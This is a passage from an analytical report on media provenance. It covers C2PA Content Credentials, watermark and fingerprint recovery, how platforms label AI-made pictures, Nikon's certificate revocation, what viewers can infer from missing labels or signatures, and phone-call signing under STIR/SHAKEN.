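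The crawler sees only the finished page, so it cannot distinguish a picture that lost its record from one that never had it. Older kinds of hidden data give some idea of how much disappears on the way. News agencies have long put captions and credits into their photographs, yet in September 2026 the crawler found that 89.3% of pictures had no embedded data of any kind. In 2018 a similar study by the company IMATAG put the figure at 80%. If signed records survived only as often as captions and credits, then even if every photographer used a signing camera, only about one news picture in ten would reach readers with its record. (This is a rough guess, since some of the bare pictures presumably never had captions.)

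Publishers can fix this, and some have. IMATAG found credits in none of USA Today's pictures in 2019, and IPTC found them in 95% in September 2026. The Washington Post's share fell from 31% to none. Across IPTC's first four runs of 2026, nine publishers that had no embedded data gained some, while 18 lost all of theirs. Probably few of the 18 decided to abandon credits. A website redesign or a changed default in the delivery network would also remove them, and readers would not notice.

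### What platforms do with a record

If the newspaper posts its photograph on a social network, the platform also makes resized copies. It can read the record first and show viewers a label, as TikTok does for AI-made uploads. The label is useful on that platform, but it may contain only the words "AI-generated", while the record names the signer and lists the edits. If the platform's copies lack the record, as LinkedIn's do, the next site to receive a copy has no record to read. Young and colleagues urge platforms to let users download the complete record.

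Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main figures behind C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms use Content Credential data internally without displaying it.

Indicator has tested the labels twice. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI-made pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label pictures made with their own AI tools.

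For the second test, in March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 pictures and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

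These tests were easy because nobody tried to hide anything and all three companies whose tools the reporter used in March mark their pictures in some form. The share of AI-made pictures that platforms label in general must be lower than in these tests, since many generators add no mark for a platform to find.

### Three companies, one vocabulary, two places

Much of the failure in March comes from a mismatch that IPTC (2026) describes. OpenAI, Google and Meta all label AI-made pictures with the same term from an IPTC vocabulary. OpenAI and Google put the term in a signed C2PA record, while Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, puts it in an unsigned data field. OpenAI and Google also use different versions of C2PA. Each platform checks only some of these places for the term.

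| Platform | OpenAI's signed record | Google's signed record | Meta's unsigned field |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read | Read | Missed |
| Pinterest | Read | Missed | Read |
| Instagram | Missed | Missed | Read, for some pictures |

Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of its test pictures. That score would be expected if three companies' tools each supplied a third of the pictures and each platform recognized pictures from two of the three. The platforms missed different pictures, so a viewer who uses both could see the same Google-made picture with a label on one and without it on the other.

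Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 pictures. If a third of them, or 35, came from its parent company's generator, it probably missed more than half of those. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

IPTC recommends that every generator write the term in both places. This would take little work, because the three companies already know how to produce one form or the other, and it would help even before any platform changed its software. It would not solve the version problem, which requires Pinterest to update its reader or Google to write a simpler record, or help on platforms that read the term but display nothing.

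### Finding a lost record again

Under C2PA, a lost record can be recovered from a copy in an online database, which is found using a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark spreads a short identifier across the picture through pixel changes too faint to notice. A fingerprint is a compact description of how the picture looks and adds nothing to it. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays nearly the same after a small change to the picture.

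Suppose the newspaper's software stores the flood photograph's record in a database and puts the record's identifier into a watermark. A reader later finds a copy of the photograph on a social network without its record. The reader's checking program extracts the identifier from the watermark, fetches the record and compares the copy's fingerprint with the one in the record. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explains that this comparison guards against someone having moved the identifier to a different picture.

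The recovered record offers less assurance than the original did because its hash still does not match the resized copy. The program can show where the picture came from, but not that the copy is unaltered.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured how often recovery works. They work for a provenance software company, which developed none of the methods they tested. They watermarked product photographs from online shop listings, altered the copies in 35 ways, from light compression to heavy cropping, and tried to find each original again. They did the same for sound and video. For each medium, the table pairs one openly available watermark with the openly licensed fingerprint that did best beside it.

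| Medium | Found by watermark | Found by fingerprint | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Sound | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 64% | 92% |

At least one of the two methods, the watermark or the fingerprint, worked for 69% of the pictures. The figure would have been 85% if they had failed independently, but they often failed on the same copies. Large crops, screenshots and pictures pasted onto other pictures defeated both. IPTC tells newsrooms that such traces can survive cropping, rotation and screenshots, but in this test that held only for small crops and slight rotations.

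The 62% figure is an average over alterations that the researchers chose, many of them severe, so it does not apply directly to pictures on the web. In a separate test of 14 routine changes, such as compression, resizing and moderate cropping, the same watermark's identifier survived intact in 85% of cases. It survived every time after ordinary JPEG compression alone. The method is therefore strongest against the routine losses in newsrooms and delivery networks, and weakest against screenshots, which are also a common way to share pictures.

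The sound watermark holds only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different identifiers, too few for a database with millions of recordings. For video, the software only checked whether a clip carried the identifier it already expected. The 92% does not cover the harder task of finding the right record without an expected identifier.

### Matches with the wrong record

A false match attaches somebody else's history to a picture. The error-correcting readers of TrustMark, the picture watermark in the table, detected a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of pictures that had none, depending on the version. In the tests, checking the identifier against the one on file removed all of these errors, so a program should never accept a mark without this check.

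The more records a fingerprint database holds, the more likely a picture is to falsely match one of them. Suppose the chance of a false match with any one record is one in ten million. With about 100,000 records, as in the researchers' test, 100 pictures that are not in the database would produce about one false match in total. With ten million records, each such picture would produce one on average. To bring the rate back to one in 100, the chance of a false match per record would have to be 100 times lower, which was beyond what the researchers could test.

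A fingerprint that tolerates small changes also tolerates dishonest ones. When the researchers replaced or altered up to a quarter of a picture, the fingerprint from the table still ranked the original first in 93% of 6,000 cases. Someone viewing an altered flood photograph might therefore receive the accurate record of the original. A program that shows the stored original beside the copy would let the viewer see the difference, and IPTC recommends storing a small version of the original for this purpose.

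The watermark can also interfere with the fingerprint. It alters the picture slightly, and one standard fingerprint, the ISCC code, no longer matched the original for 62% of watermarked pictures. The database therefore has to store the fingerprint of the version that the newspaper publishes. Newsrooms that fingerprint pictures when they enter the library and watermark them at publication would lose many matches without knowing why.

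Young and colleagues accept a record recovered through a watermark as strong evidence if the record is valid. They would show fingerprint matches only to investigators, who can examine each one by hand. The benchmark's results support that caution. A determined opponent who knows the method can defeat either the watermark or the fingerprint, and Kazempourradi and colleagues advise treating any match as a pointer to a possible record that still needs confirming.

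### Who can read the marks

A watermark is useful only to those who have the software to read it. Young and colleagues distinguish watermarks that only the company's own staff can read from those that selected partners or the public can read. Wider access lets more viewers read the mark, but it also helps people who want to study it and defeat it. IPTC therefore expects most watermarks to remain commercial secrets. TrustMark is open to everyone, and IPTC considers it suitable only for protecting against accidental loss.

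The result is many incompatible systems. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks. Under the current rules, a checking program has to query every system on the list to see if one can identify a picture. One proposal is to add a simple open watermark that only identifies which system to query. C2PA describes this in its guidance but has not made it part of the standard. The databases also cost money to run, and Young and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to organise them or whether there should be one or many.

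Google adds its own watermark, SynthID, to pictures from Gemini alongside the signed record because, as *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains, the record is easy to remove. OpenAI has announced that it will adopt SynthID too. A single detector could then recognise pictures from two of the biggest generators, even after a platform had dropped their records. This doesn't affect the many small apps and models run at home that don't mark their pictures.

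Other companies have not made their marks so easy to check. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. A newsroom checking a suspicious picture would have to try all six and would still have no detector for the other seven companies.

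## Valid credentials on false content

Some Content Credentials do reach the viewer intact. If the checking program then finds that every signature is valid, it has established a fairly narrow set of facts, all of which can be true of a misleading picture.

### What a passing check establishes

Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's assessment of the technology, lists three states a record can reach: well-formed, valid and trusted. Each state includes the requirements of the one before it.

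| State | What the checking program has established | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The record has the parts that the standard requires | Somebody has altered the record or the picture |
| Valid | The signature fits, and the picture matches the record | The signer is a stranger using any name they like |
| Trusted | An authority on the program's trust list stands behind the signer's certificate | The signer's statements are wrong |

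If the newspaper's flood photograph reaches the trusted state, the reader knows that the holder of a recognised certificate signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the parts of the file that the hash covers.

The statements are still only the signer's word. If a camera's clock is a year slow, the camera signs the wrong date and the record still passes validation. Makers of signing products can also add their own types of assertion, according to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. An identity assertion links a picture to a named person or organisation, and C2PA says in its security guidance that the reliability of that link depends on the identity scheme the assertion's creator chose.

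### A staged rescue and a false caption

Suppose a politician's staff take a rubber boat to a flooded car park and ask volunteers to sit in it while the politician pulls them to safety. A camera that supports C2PA photographs the scene and attaches a signed record to the picture. The record can accurately describe the picture as "Digital capture sampled from real life", because the camera photographed a physical scene. The time, place and hash are also correct. A newspaper that believes the staff's story adds its own signature in good faith. Viewers conclude that the politician rescued somebody, and the record makes the story easier to believe because it removes the suspicion that AI made the picture.

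Staging matters most when nobody looks beyond the authentication check. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) argues that AI systems need authentic images when they help decide matters such as insurance claims after car accidents. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells authentication technology. Verified times and places would expose a claimant who sent an old photograph or one taken in another town, but not a claimant who parked an already dented car at a junction and photographed it there. Ibrahim accepts that authentication is "not a silver bullet", and an insurer would still need other evidence, such as a police report.

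A false caption can mislead viewers without anyone staging a scene. Suppose a photographer signs a genuine picture of a flood in 2024, and two years later somebody posts the unaltered file with the words "Mill Street this morning". The hash covers the file but not the caption, so the check passes. Viewers can discover the lie from the record, but only if it includes the date or place and they open it. Publishers sometimes remove those details to protect a source, which also removes the evidence against the caption.

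A signer can instead put the caption inside the record, where nobody else can change it unnoticed. A false caption there would be an insider lie, but the signature would show who signed it.

### Nikon withdraws its certificates

In September 2025, a flaw in Nikon's Z6III camera allowed valid signatures to vouch for images that were not authentic.

Nikon released the signing feature on 27 August in a camera software update, mainly for media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trustworthiness. Adam Horshack, a photographer and long-time reader of the website Nikon Rumors, found the flaw. Nikon confirmed it on 4 September and suspended its authenticity service the next day with a short public notice that did not describe the fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

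About two weeks later, Nikon emailed customers registered for the service to say it would stop issuing certificates. It also confirmed that it would revoke every certificate already issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

Revoking a certificate affects every picture signed with it, so photographers who had used the service as intended lost the certificate's support for their genuine pictures too. A trusted timestamp can limit this damage when a thief steals a key on a known date, because a checking program can in principle still accept pictures signed earlier. It could not have helped much here, because the flaw was in the software that introduced signing, so there was no safe earlier period. A newspaper could still sign one of these pictures with its own certificate, but it would be vouching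 for the photographer without the camera's evidence. Probably few published pictures were affected, because Nikon suspended the service after only nine days.

According to heise's *Photo news*, Horshack showed that other checking sites still accepted the false pictures. Nikon cannot fully solve this problem alone (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025), because revocation works only if the checking program checks whether a certificate has been revoked, and Nikon does not control other organisations' programs. Nikon also sent its email to photographers, not to people who had received signed pictures. A genuine picture could therefore fail on a site that checked for revocation while a false one passed on a site that did not.

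Canon has since introduced its own service for news organisations, announced in May and initially offered in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). The service issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks the history of pictures from two camera models. A company that does all of this itself can act quickly on its own revocations, but checking a picture that has left its system still depends on other people's software.

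### Who may sign

The standard is open, so anyone can sign a record, but a checking program recognises only signers, such as camera makers and publishers, whose certificates come from an authority on its trust list. In June 2025, C2PA opened a conformance programme to assess these authorities and the products that sign and check records. Makers of signing products must show that they follow the standard and protect their keys.

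These tests are technical, so a broadcaster that publishes propaganda could in principle pass them if its equipment were secure. They are still worth having, because the security of the signing device affects how much a signature proves. According to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, content signed in a high-security environment can be validated with high confidence. Microsoft wants viewing programs to distinguish stronger signals from weaker ones, which a single "trusted" mark cannot do.

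A record can be valid even if its signer is not on the list, but the program cannot treat it as trusted. The program's designer has to decide whether to show a warning, show the signer's name as unrecognised or show nothing. Each of these choices treats honest newcomers and swindlers alike. SFO Museum's *Asserting claims* (2026) describes a museum's experiments with signing its own digital files. If such a museum signed C2PA records with a certificate it had made itself, programs would treat its pictures the same way as a forger's.

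Showing the signer's name without its status would be risky. Paquin (2025), who supports the standard, points out that fake credentials cannot impersonate a real signer but can still mislead people, much as lookalike web addresses do. A viewer might not notice that one letter in a newspaper's name had been changed. The check would correctly show that the impostor's certificate does not lead back to a listed authority, but a viewer who looked only at the name would miss this.

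Programs can also use different lists. According to Microsoft, IPTC keeps a separate list of verified news publishers that works with C2PA. A program that uses this list can recognise a newspaper's signature that another program reports as unknown, even when the picture and its record are identical. "Unknown" may therefore reflect the program's choice of list and not anything suspicious about the newspaper.

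### What a detector's "yes" means

Watermarks do not depend on a trust list, but researchers have shown that outsiders can forge some of them as well as remove them. A forged watermark makes a genuine photograph look AI-made, so a minister photographed taking a bribe could cite a detector's result to call the picture a fake. A signature is better protected against forgery because it requires a secret key and its hash ties it to one file, whereas most watermarks are not tied to a particular picture.

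A positive result therefore means that the detector has found a pattern, not that a particular company's generator put it there. Ordinary errors make the result even less reliable. When few of the pictures a newsroom checks carry a watermark, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, just as they can when few vehicles send false messages. Forgery may add very few false alarms, but a forger would choose the photograph that matters most.

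Signed records and watermarks can also contradict each other. One picture can carry a valid record that mentions only human editing and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made. Both pass because the two checks are independent. A program would have to read both to report the conflict, and a person would then have to find out which was right.

### The charge of overpromising

In January 2024, after a White House order had called for watermarks on AI output, *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking*, from the American research institute RAND, argued that hype might be masking practical problems that had already kept watermarks from wide use for other purposes, such as managing copyrights. According to the consultancy Rubin Lake, RAND's later commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, warns against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver. The consultancy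 advises organisations to explain in writing, to their own staff and the public, what provenance does and does not prove.

Ziv (2026) goes further in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, arguing that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. The staged rescue shows how that could happen, since a viewer who might have doubted an unmarked picture accepts a marked one. But the mark also helps viewers who would otherwise dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-made. Whether the mark does more good than harm depends on how viewers interpret it, which the standard's design does not determine.

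C2PA's supporters reply that the standard records where a file came from and does not judge whether it is true. The specification deliberately does not rate provenance information as good or bad. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019 to promote the technology, says in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that its founding question was how people can understand what media is and how it was made. Paquin compares a Content Credential to a garment label that gives the garment's origin. On this view, a viewer who knows the source can judge that source by its past conduct, and a program that presents the record as proof of truth misuses it.

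The reply describes the design accurately, because no signature could tell a staged rescue from a real one, but it is a weaker answer to a complaint about promises. C2PA says its specifications aim to tackle "the extraordinary challenge of trusting media", which is much broader than recording origins. World Privacy Forum reports that some people who have implemented or evaluated C2PA think its goals have expanded over time to cover more problems. According to Fortune (2025), the Forum also says that people widely misunderstand C2PA, which does not detect deepfakes. Supporters cannot blame all of that confusion on careless viewers when C2PA describes its own goal so broadly.

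*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* raises a separate criticism, about origin itself. It analyses C2PA's core protocols with formal methods, which means describing a protocol mathematically and checking whether any permitted sequence of steps can defeat its goals. It finds that the specifications fail to achieve the security goals C2PA claims for them, as well as other goals that any trustworthy provenance system needs. The paper calls C2PA promising but warns that relying on it too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers. C2PA released version 2.5 in October 2026, after the analysis appeared, so some of the findings may no longer apply.

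The supporters' reply about truth does not answer this criticism, because if a record can be wrong about who signed a file or whether anyone changed it, the viewer cannot rely even on the file's origin. A sound specification would not remove the risk, because each maker still has to build it correctly. Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, recommends continuing to look for weaknesses in these systems. In Nikon's case, a photographer outside the company found the weakness.

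## What a missing signal tells the receiver

Most pictures, vehicles and web requests carry no signal, so receivers have to interpret a missing signal far more often than a false one. How much they can infer from a missing signal depends on how many honest parties send signals.

### A thousand pictures in a feed

Suppose 20% of the pictures in a social media feed are AI-made, and 30% of those reach the viewer with an "AI-generated" label. Out of 1,000 pictures, 200 are AI-made, and 60 of those are labelled. The other 140 appear alongside 800 real photographs, so about 15% of the 940 unlabelled pictures are AI-made. A missing label therefore lowers the viewer's estimate that a picture is AI-made only slightly, from 20% to 15%.

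This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which revises a probability by weighing each explanation according to how often it would produce the evidence. An AI-made picture lacks a label 70% of the time and a real photograph always lacks one, so a missing label is slight evidence that the picture is a real photograph. If s is the share of pictures that are AI-made and c is the share of AI-made pictures that carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made is s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)].

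A credential on real photographs has the opposite effect, because a picture without one is more likely to be AI-made. If r is the share of real photographs that carry a credential, the chance that a picture without one is AI-made is s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − r)].

| Mark | Share that carry it | AI-made pictures without it | Real photographs without it | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
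| Label on AI-made pictures | 30% | 140 | 800 | 15% |
| Label on AI-made pictures | 95% | 10 | 800 | 1% |
| Credential on real photographs | 0.22% | 200 | 798 | 20% |
| Credential on real photographs | 90% | 200 | 80 | 71% |

The percentages in the second column are invented for illustration, except 0.22%, which is IPTC's July 2026 figure for news pictures. "Credential" here means a record that a camera took the picture, because AI generators sign records too. The 0.22% is generous by that definition, since no camera maker had signed any of those pictures. The calculation assumes that labels never appear on real photographs, that nobody forges a credential, that the picture is a random one from the feed, and that the viewer knows the shares.

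The probability that an unsigned picture is AI-made also depends on how much of the feed is AI-made. If that share were only 5%, the 71% in the last row would fall to 34%. The probability also falls when platforms drop credentials. At the original share, if 90% of photographers signed but platforms dropped half of the records, viewers would see credentials on only 45% of real photographs, and an unsigned picture would be 31% likely to be AI-made.

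### A silent road and an unsigned request

At the crossroads with the hidden side street, suppose a vehicle is approaching on one in ten of the driver's arrivals. If 10% of vehicles have radios, the driver's car receives no message on 990 of 1,000 arrivals, and a vehicle is coming on 90 of those, or 9%, so the driver learns almost nothing from silence. At 90% coverage, a vehicle is coming on 1.1% of silent arrivals, or about one in 91. That rate would be reassuring when judging a picture, but it is far too high for a driver deciding whether to cross without looking. Silence should therefore never justify driving faster, though a message can justify braking.

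A website can learn more from a missing signature if the request names a particular agent. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive under the name of one company's agent, and 100 come from impostors. If the company signs 40% of its own requests, 540 real ones arrive unsigned, and an unsigned request has a 16% chance of coming from an impostor. If the company signs 99%, only nine real requests arrive unsigned, and the chance rises to 92%. But if a request names only an ordinary browser, the website learns nothing from a missing signature, because people's browsers do not sign requests.

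### The implied truth effect

Readers seem to make a rough version of this inference without doing the arithmetic. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that someone who follows Bayes' rule should believe a headline a little more when it has no warning from fact-checkers, because they may have examined it and found nothing wrong. In the paper's experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, 12 of them false. Some participants saw no warnings, and others saw a "disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. The tag lowered the rated accuracy of those six by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the ratings of the untagged headlines, true and false alike, by 0.011.

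The second experiment had 1,568 participants, all of whom said they sometimes shared political content online. This time a red "FALSE" stamp appeared on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Participants would have considered sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% when no headline had a stamp.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the effect is "actually perfectly rational". This fits the experiment, in which 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. Somebody who trusted an unstamped headline would have been right 80% of the time, against 50% without any stamps. The harm came from the four false ones, which gained credibility even though nobody had checked them. When the researchers also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because readers could tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked.

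Labels for AI-made pictures have a similar but smaller effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. Labels on three of the six AI pictures lowered belief in those pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057, about a fifth as much. Most of that rise seems to have come from real photographs, which would be a benefit, but the study was too small to be sure. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

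A real photograph can accompany a false claim, and viewers do not always judge the two separately. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 24 posts that paired true or false claims with real or AI-made pictures.

With labels present, participants were slightly better at rejecting false claims shown with AI-made pictures (84.9% correct, against 82.1% without labels). But they were more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims beside labelled AI pictures. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They had apparently taken "AI-generated" to mean "false" and the absence of a label to mean "true". Someone who makes that mistake would be more likely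 to believe a caption that puts this morning's date on a real flood photograph from 2024.

Other experiments found no such effect. In Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), AI labels on some headlines made no significant difference to how people rated the others. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures may work differently from text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about a basic income. A line saying ChatGPT had written it lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, but did not change people's support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that messages persuaded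 1,601 Americans equally well with or without a label.

The experiments suggest that labelling some pictures makes unlabelled ones a little more believable, while the evidence for text is mixed. All the experiments were short surveys, and nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over months of browsing.

There is less evidence on Content Credentials themselves. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), by Feng and colleagues, tested displays modelled on them, including some that marked a record as incomplete or invalid. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants confused the credibility of the picture with that of the provenance display.

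People also have a reason to leave labels off. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, reports that labelled posts can attract less engagement, which could also discourage disclosure. Some unlabelled AI pictures will therefore come from people who are not trying to deceive anyone but do not want to lose trust or engagement.

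### The liar's dividend

A missing credential can also help someone disown a real recording. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that people caught in the act get from convincing fakes, because they can claim that the evidence against them is fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. When the scandal was described in a written report, politicians who did this won more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, and the tactic worked with voters of different parties. It largely failed when there was video, and the study found no loss of general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact-check could wipe out the gain. The results were first published in 2023, and video may be a weaker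 safeguard now that fakes are better and more common.

A real case from Sudan fits the finding that such denials often fail when there is a recording. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a recording of him was an AI fake, but investigators later showed it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares the public's response with its response to an actual deepfake. People trusted Ardol's post less than the deepfake, and many cited his reputation, not the sound or the picture, as their reason.

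In court, a denial can help the defendant even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who says somebody cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. The claim can delay the trial, force the prosecution into an expensive dispute between experts, and weaken the evidence.

Signatures would help people whose recordings are signed, but they would make it harder for everybody else to be believed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a Bayes calculation like the one above. As more genuine recordings carry credentials, an unsigned one becomes easier to deny, which the book calls "a price on not signing". Eventually, political campaigns sign every recording they want people to believe, and the only unsigned recordings are those nobody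 vouches for.

That may describe campaign videos, but many of the recordings that politicians most want to deny come from people who had good reasons not to sign, such as an employee secretly recording on a phone. For these recordings, the right coverage figure is the share of real leaks that carry credentials, not the share of all real recordings. Suppose a fifth of supposed leaks are fake and only 2% of real leaks are signed. An unsigned leak would then still be about 20% likely to be fake, however many press photographers sign their work. A politician who says "every genuine recording has a signature nowadays" is using the wrong figure, and much of the audience may not notice.

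### Accept, refuse or check

Receivers have to choose a rule for whatever arrives without a signal. The next table compares three simple rules on the same 1,000 pictures, under the same assumptions.

| Rule for pictures without a credential | 0.22% of real photographs have one | 90% of real photographs have one |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | Lets in 200 AI-made pictures | Lets in 200 AI-made pictures |
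| Refuse them all | Loses 798 real photographs | Loses 80 real photographs |
| Check each one by other means | Leaves 998 pictures to check | Leaves 280 pictures to check |

So few pictures are signed today that a newsroom refusing all unsigned ones would have almost none to use. Accepting everything does the same harm however many pictures are signed, so it gives nobody a reason to sign. Checking unsigned pictures is the best of the three options if the receiver has the resources, and it takes less work as more pictures are signed because staff have fewer left to check.

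A receiver can also adjust the rule to the stakes. The restaurant could show its menu to any program that asks, signed or not, but phone the customer before accepting an unsigned program's booking for forty people. A newspaper could publish an unsigned picture of a village fête after a quick look, but call the photographer if the picture showed a minister taking money. A car that receives no messages can be cautious by approaching the crossroads as if it had no radio.

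As with agents, receivers can be stricter when a sender has promised to sign everything. If a newspaper has made that promise, an unsigned picture on its own website would deserve suspicion, but an unsigned copy on a social network would not.

The experiment with "TRUE" stamps suggests that receivers should also tell people what they have not checked. A platform could display "no record found, as with most genuine photographs" instead of nothing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend looking for ways to certify authentic material as well as labelling AI-made pictures, partly because their participants already tended to judge too many claims false. They cite YouTube, which can tell viewers that a camera captured a video.

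### Honest people without a signal

In the table, 80 real photographers lose out under the strict rule even when 90% of their colleagues sign. Compared with those who sign, more of these 80 will probably have old cameras, little money or a reason to hide, or work for a small organisation.

Legitimate senders that don't sign their requests are more likely to be blocked as others start signing, even if their own behavior doesn't change. Suppose a website receives 900 requests a day from large AI companies' crawlers, 50 from small archives and link checkers, and 50 from abusive programs. If nobody signs, 5% of unsigned requests are abusive. Once the large companies all sign, only 100 unsigned requests remain and half of them are abusive, so the site has much more reason to block them all.

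Some people cannot join at any price they could reasonably pay. The owner of a fifteen-year-old van may be able to buy an add-on radio, but a child on a bicycle has no equivalent. The World Privacy Forum mentions a camera maker that planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence. Other owners of the same camera would produce unsigned pictures even if they wanted signed ones.

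The Forum also describes C2PA's design guidance for gaps in a picture's history. If an unrecognised party has edited the file, the guidance suggests telling viewers about an "untrusted edit" and that "something unknown or untrusted happened". A researcher who used the technology to document an election told the Forum that warnings about an "unknown" origin would confuse people and make them distrust the pictures. The cause in that case was a certificate missing from the trust list, not a problem with the pictures.

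For people in danger, signing can be worse than staying unsigned. An election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission warned that wider use increases the threat of persecution, because a record can identify a smartphone and its owner. C2PA's own study of possible harms says that governments could use digital certificates issued to citizens to suppress speech or persecute journalists. It also acknowledges that some tools may add sensitive details automatically, and that details a user has removed may still be accessible elsewhere.

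C2PA's supporters have several replies. Under the specification, makers should let people choose whether to include details such as their name or location, and users can redact some of them. In January 2024 the drafters removed statements about named people from the core standard, and a separate group now handles them. A photographer can therefore sign a picture as taken by a camera without giving a name. A picture can also count as valid when its signer is not on the trust list. One of the main drafters told the Forum that critics should judge the specification separately from the products that implement it, and that most of the forged pictures that passed as authentic were authenticated because of faults in products.

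Removing names from the core standard is an improvement, but a record can still identify a phone. A redacted file shows that something was removed, and users cannot redact the list of edits. C2PA also cannot make manufacturers follow its privacy advice.

Making signing optional gives people good protection only while few others sign. At 0.22% coverage, a photographer who declines to sign loses nothing, because viewers cannot infer anything from a missing credential. At 90%, a viewer who knows only the averages would think the same unsigned picture was probably AI-made. A newspaper can reduce that suspicion by checking the picture itself and signing it under its own name, as IPTC's advice on protecting sources allows. This helps photographers who can reach a newspaper that viewers trust, but not those who post directly to the public.

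## What legal mandates achieve

When joining is optional, many parties stay out because each is waiting for the others. A law can end the wait by requiring them all to join at once. The American plan to require message radios in cars never took effect, so its benefits remain forecasts. Governments have required signals from ships since the early 2000s and from American phone companies since 2021, so there is now evidence of how those mandates work in practice.

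### How a phone company vouches for a number

For decades, phones displayed whatever number the calling side supplied, so a fraudster could appear to be the recipient's bank. The American remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards under which phone companies sign calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes how it works. The company where a call starts adds a signed statement to the message that sets up the call, giving the company's name, the calling number and a grade. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the grade in deciding whether to block the call or mark it as likely spam.

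The grade shows how much the first company claims to know. An A means it knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified that right. A C means it knows neither, often because the call came from abroad and the company is only passing it on.

Callers don't sign their own calls, so the reliability of a call's grade depends on how well the phone company that awards it knows its customers. The caller also pays that company. Numeracle, a firm that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that this is a conflict of interest, because phone companies earn more when they carry more calls.

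The FCC (2020) had planned to require the major phone companies to sign calls only if they did not do so voluntarily by the end of 2019. They did not, and Congress ordered a mandate in the TRACED Act, a law against robocalls (automated calls). A later FCC (2020) order required phone companies to start signing by 30 June 2021, but only on the parts of their networks that use internet technology.

### Half of calls still arrive unsigned

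In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). The share was 44.5% in February (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026*, 2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and counts calls its customers receive from other phone companies, so its figures may not match the whole network.

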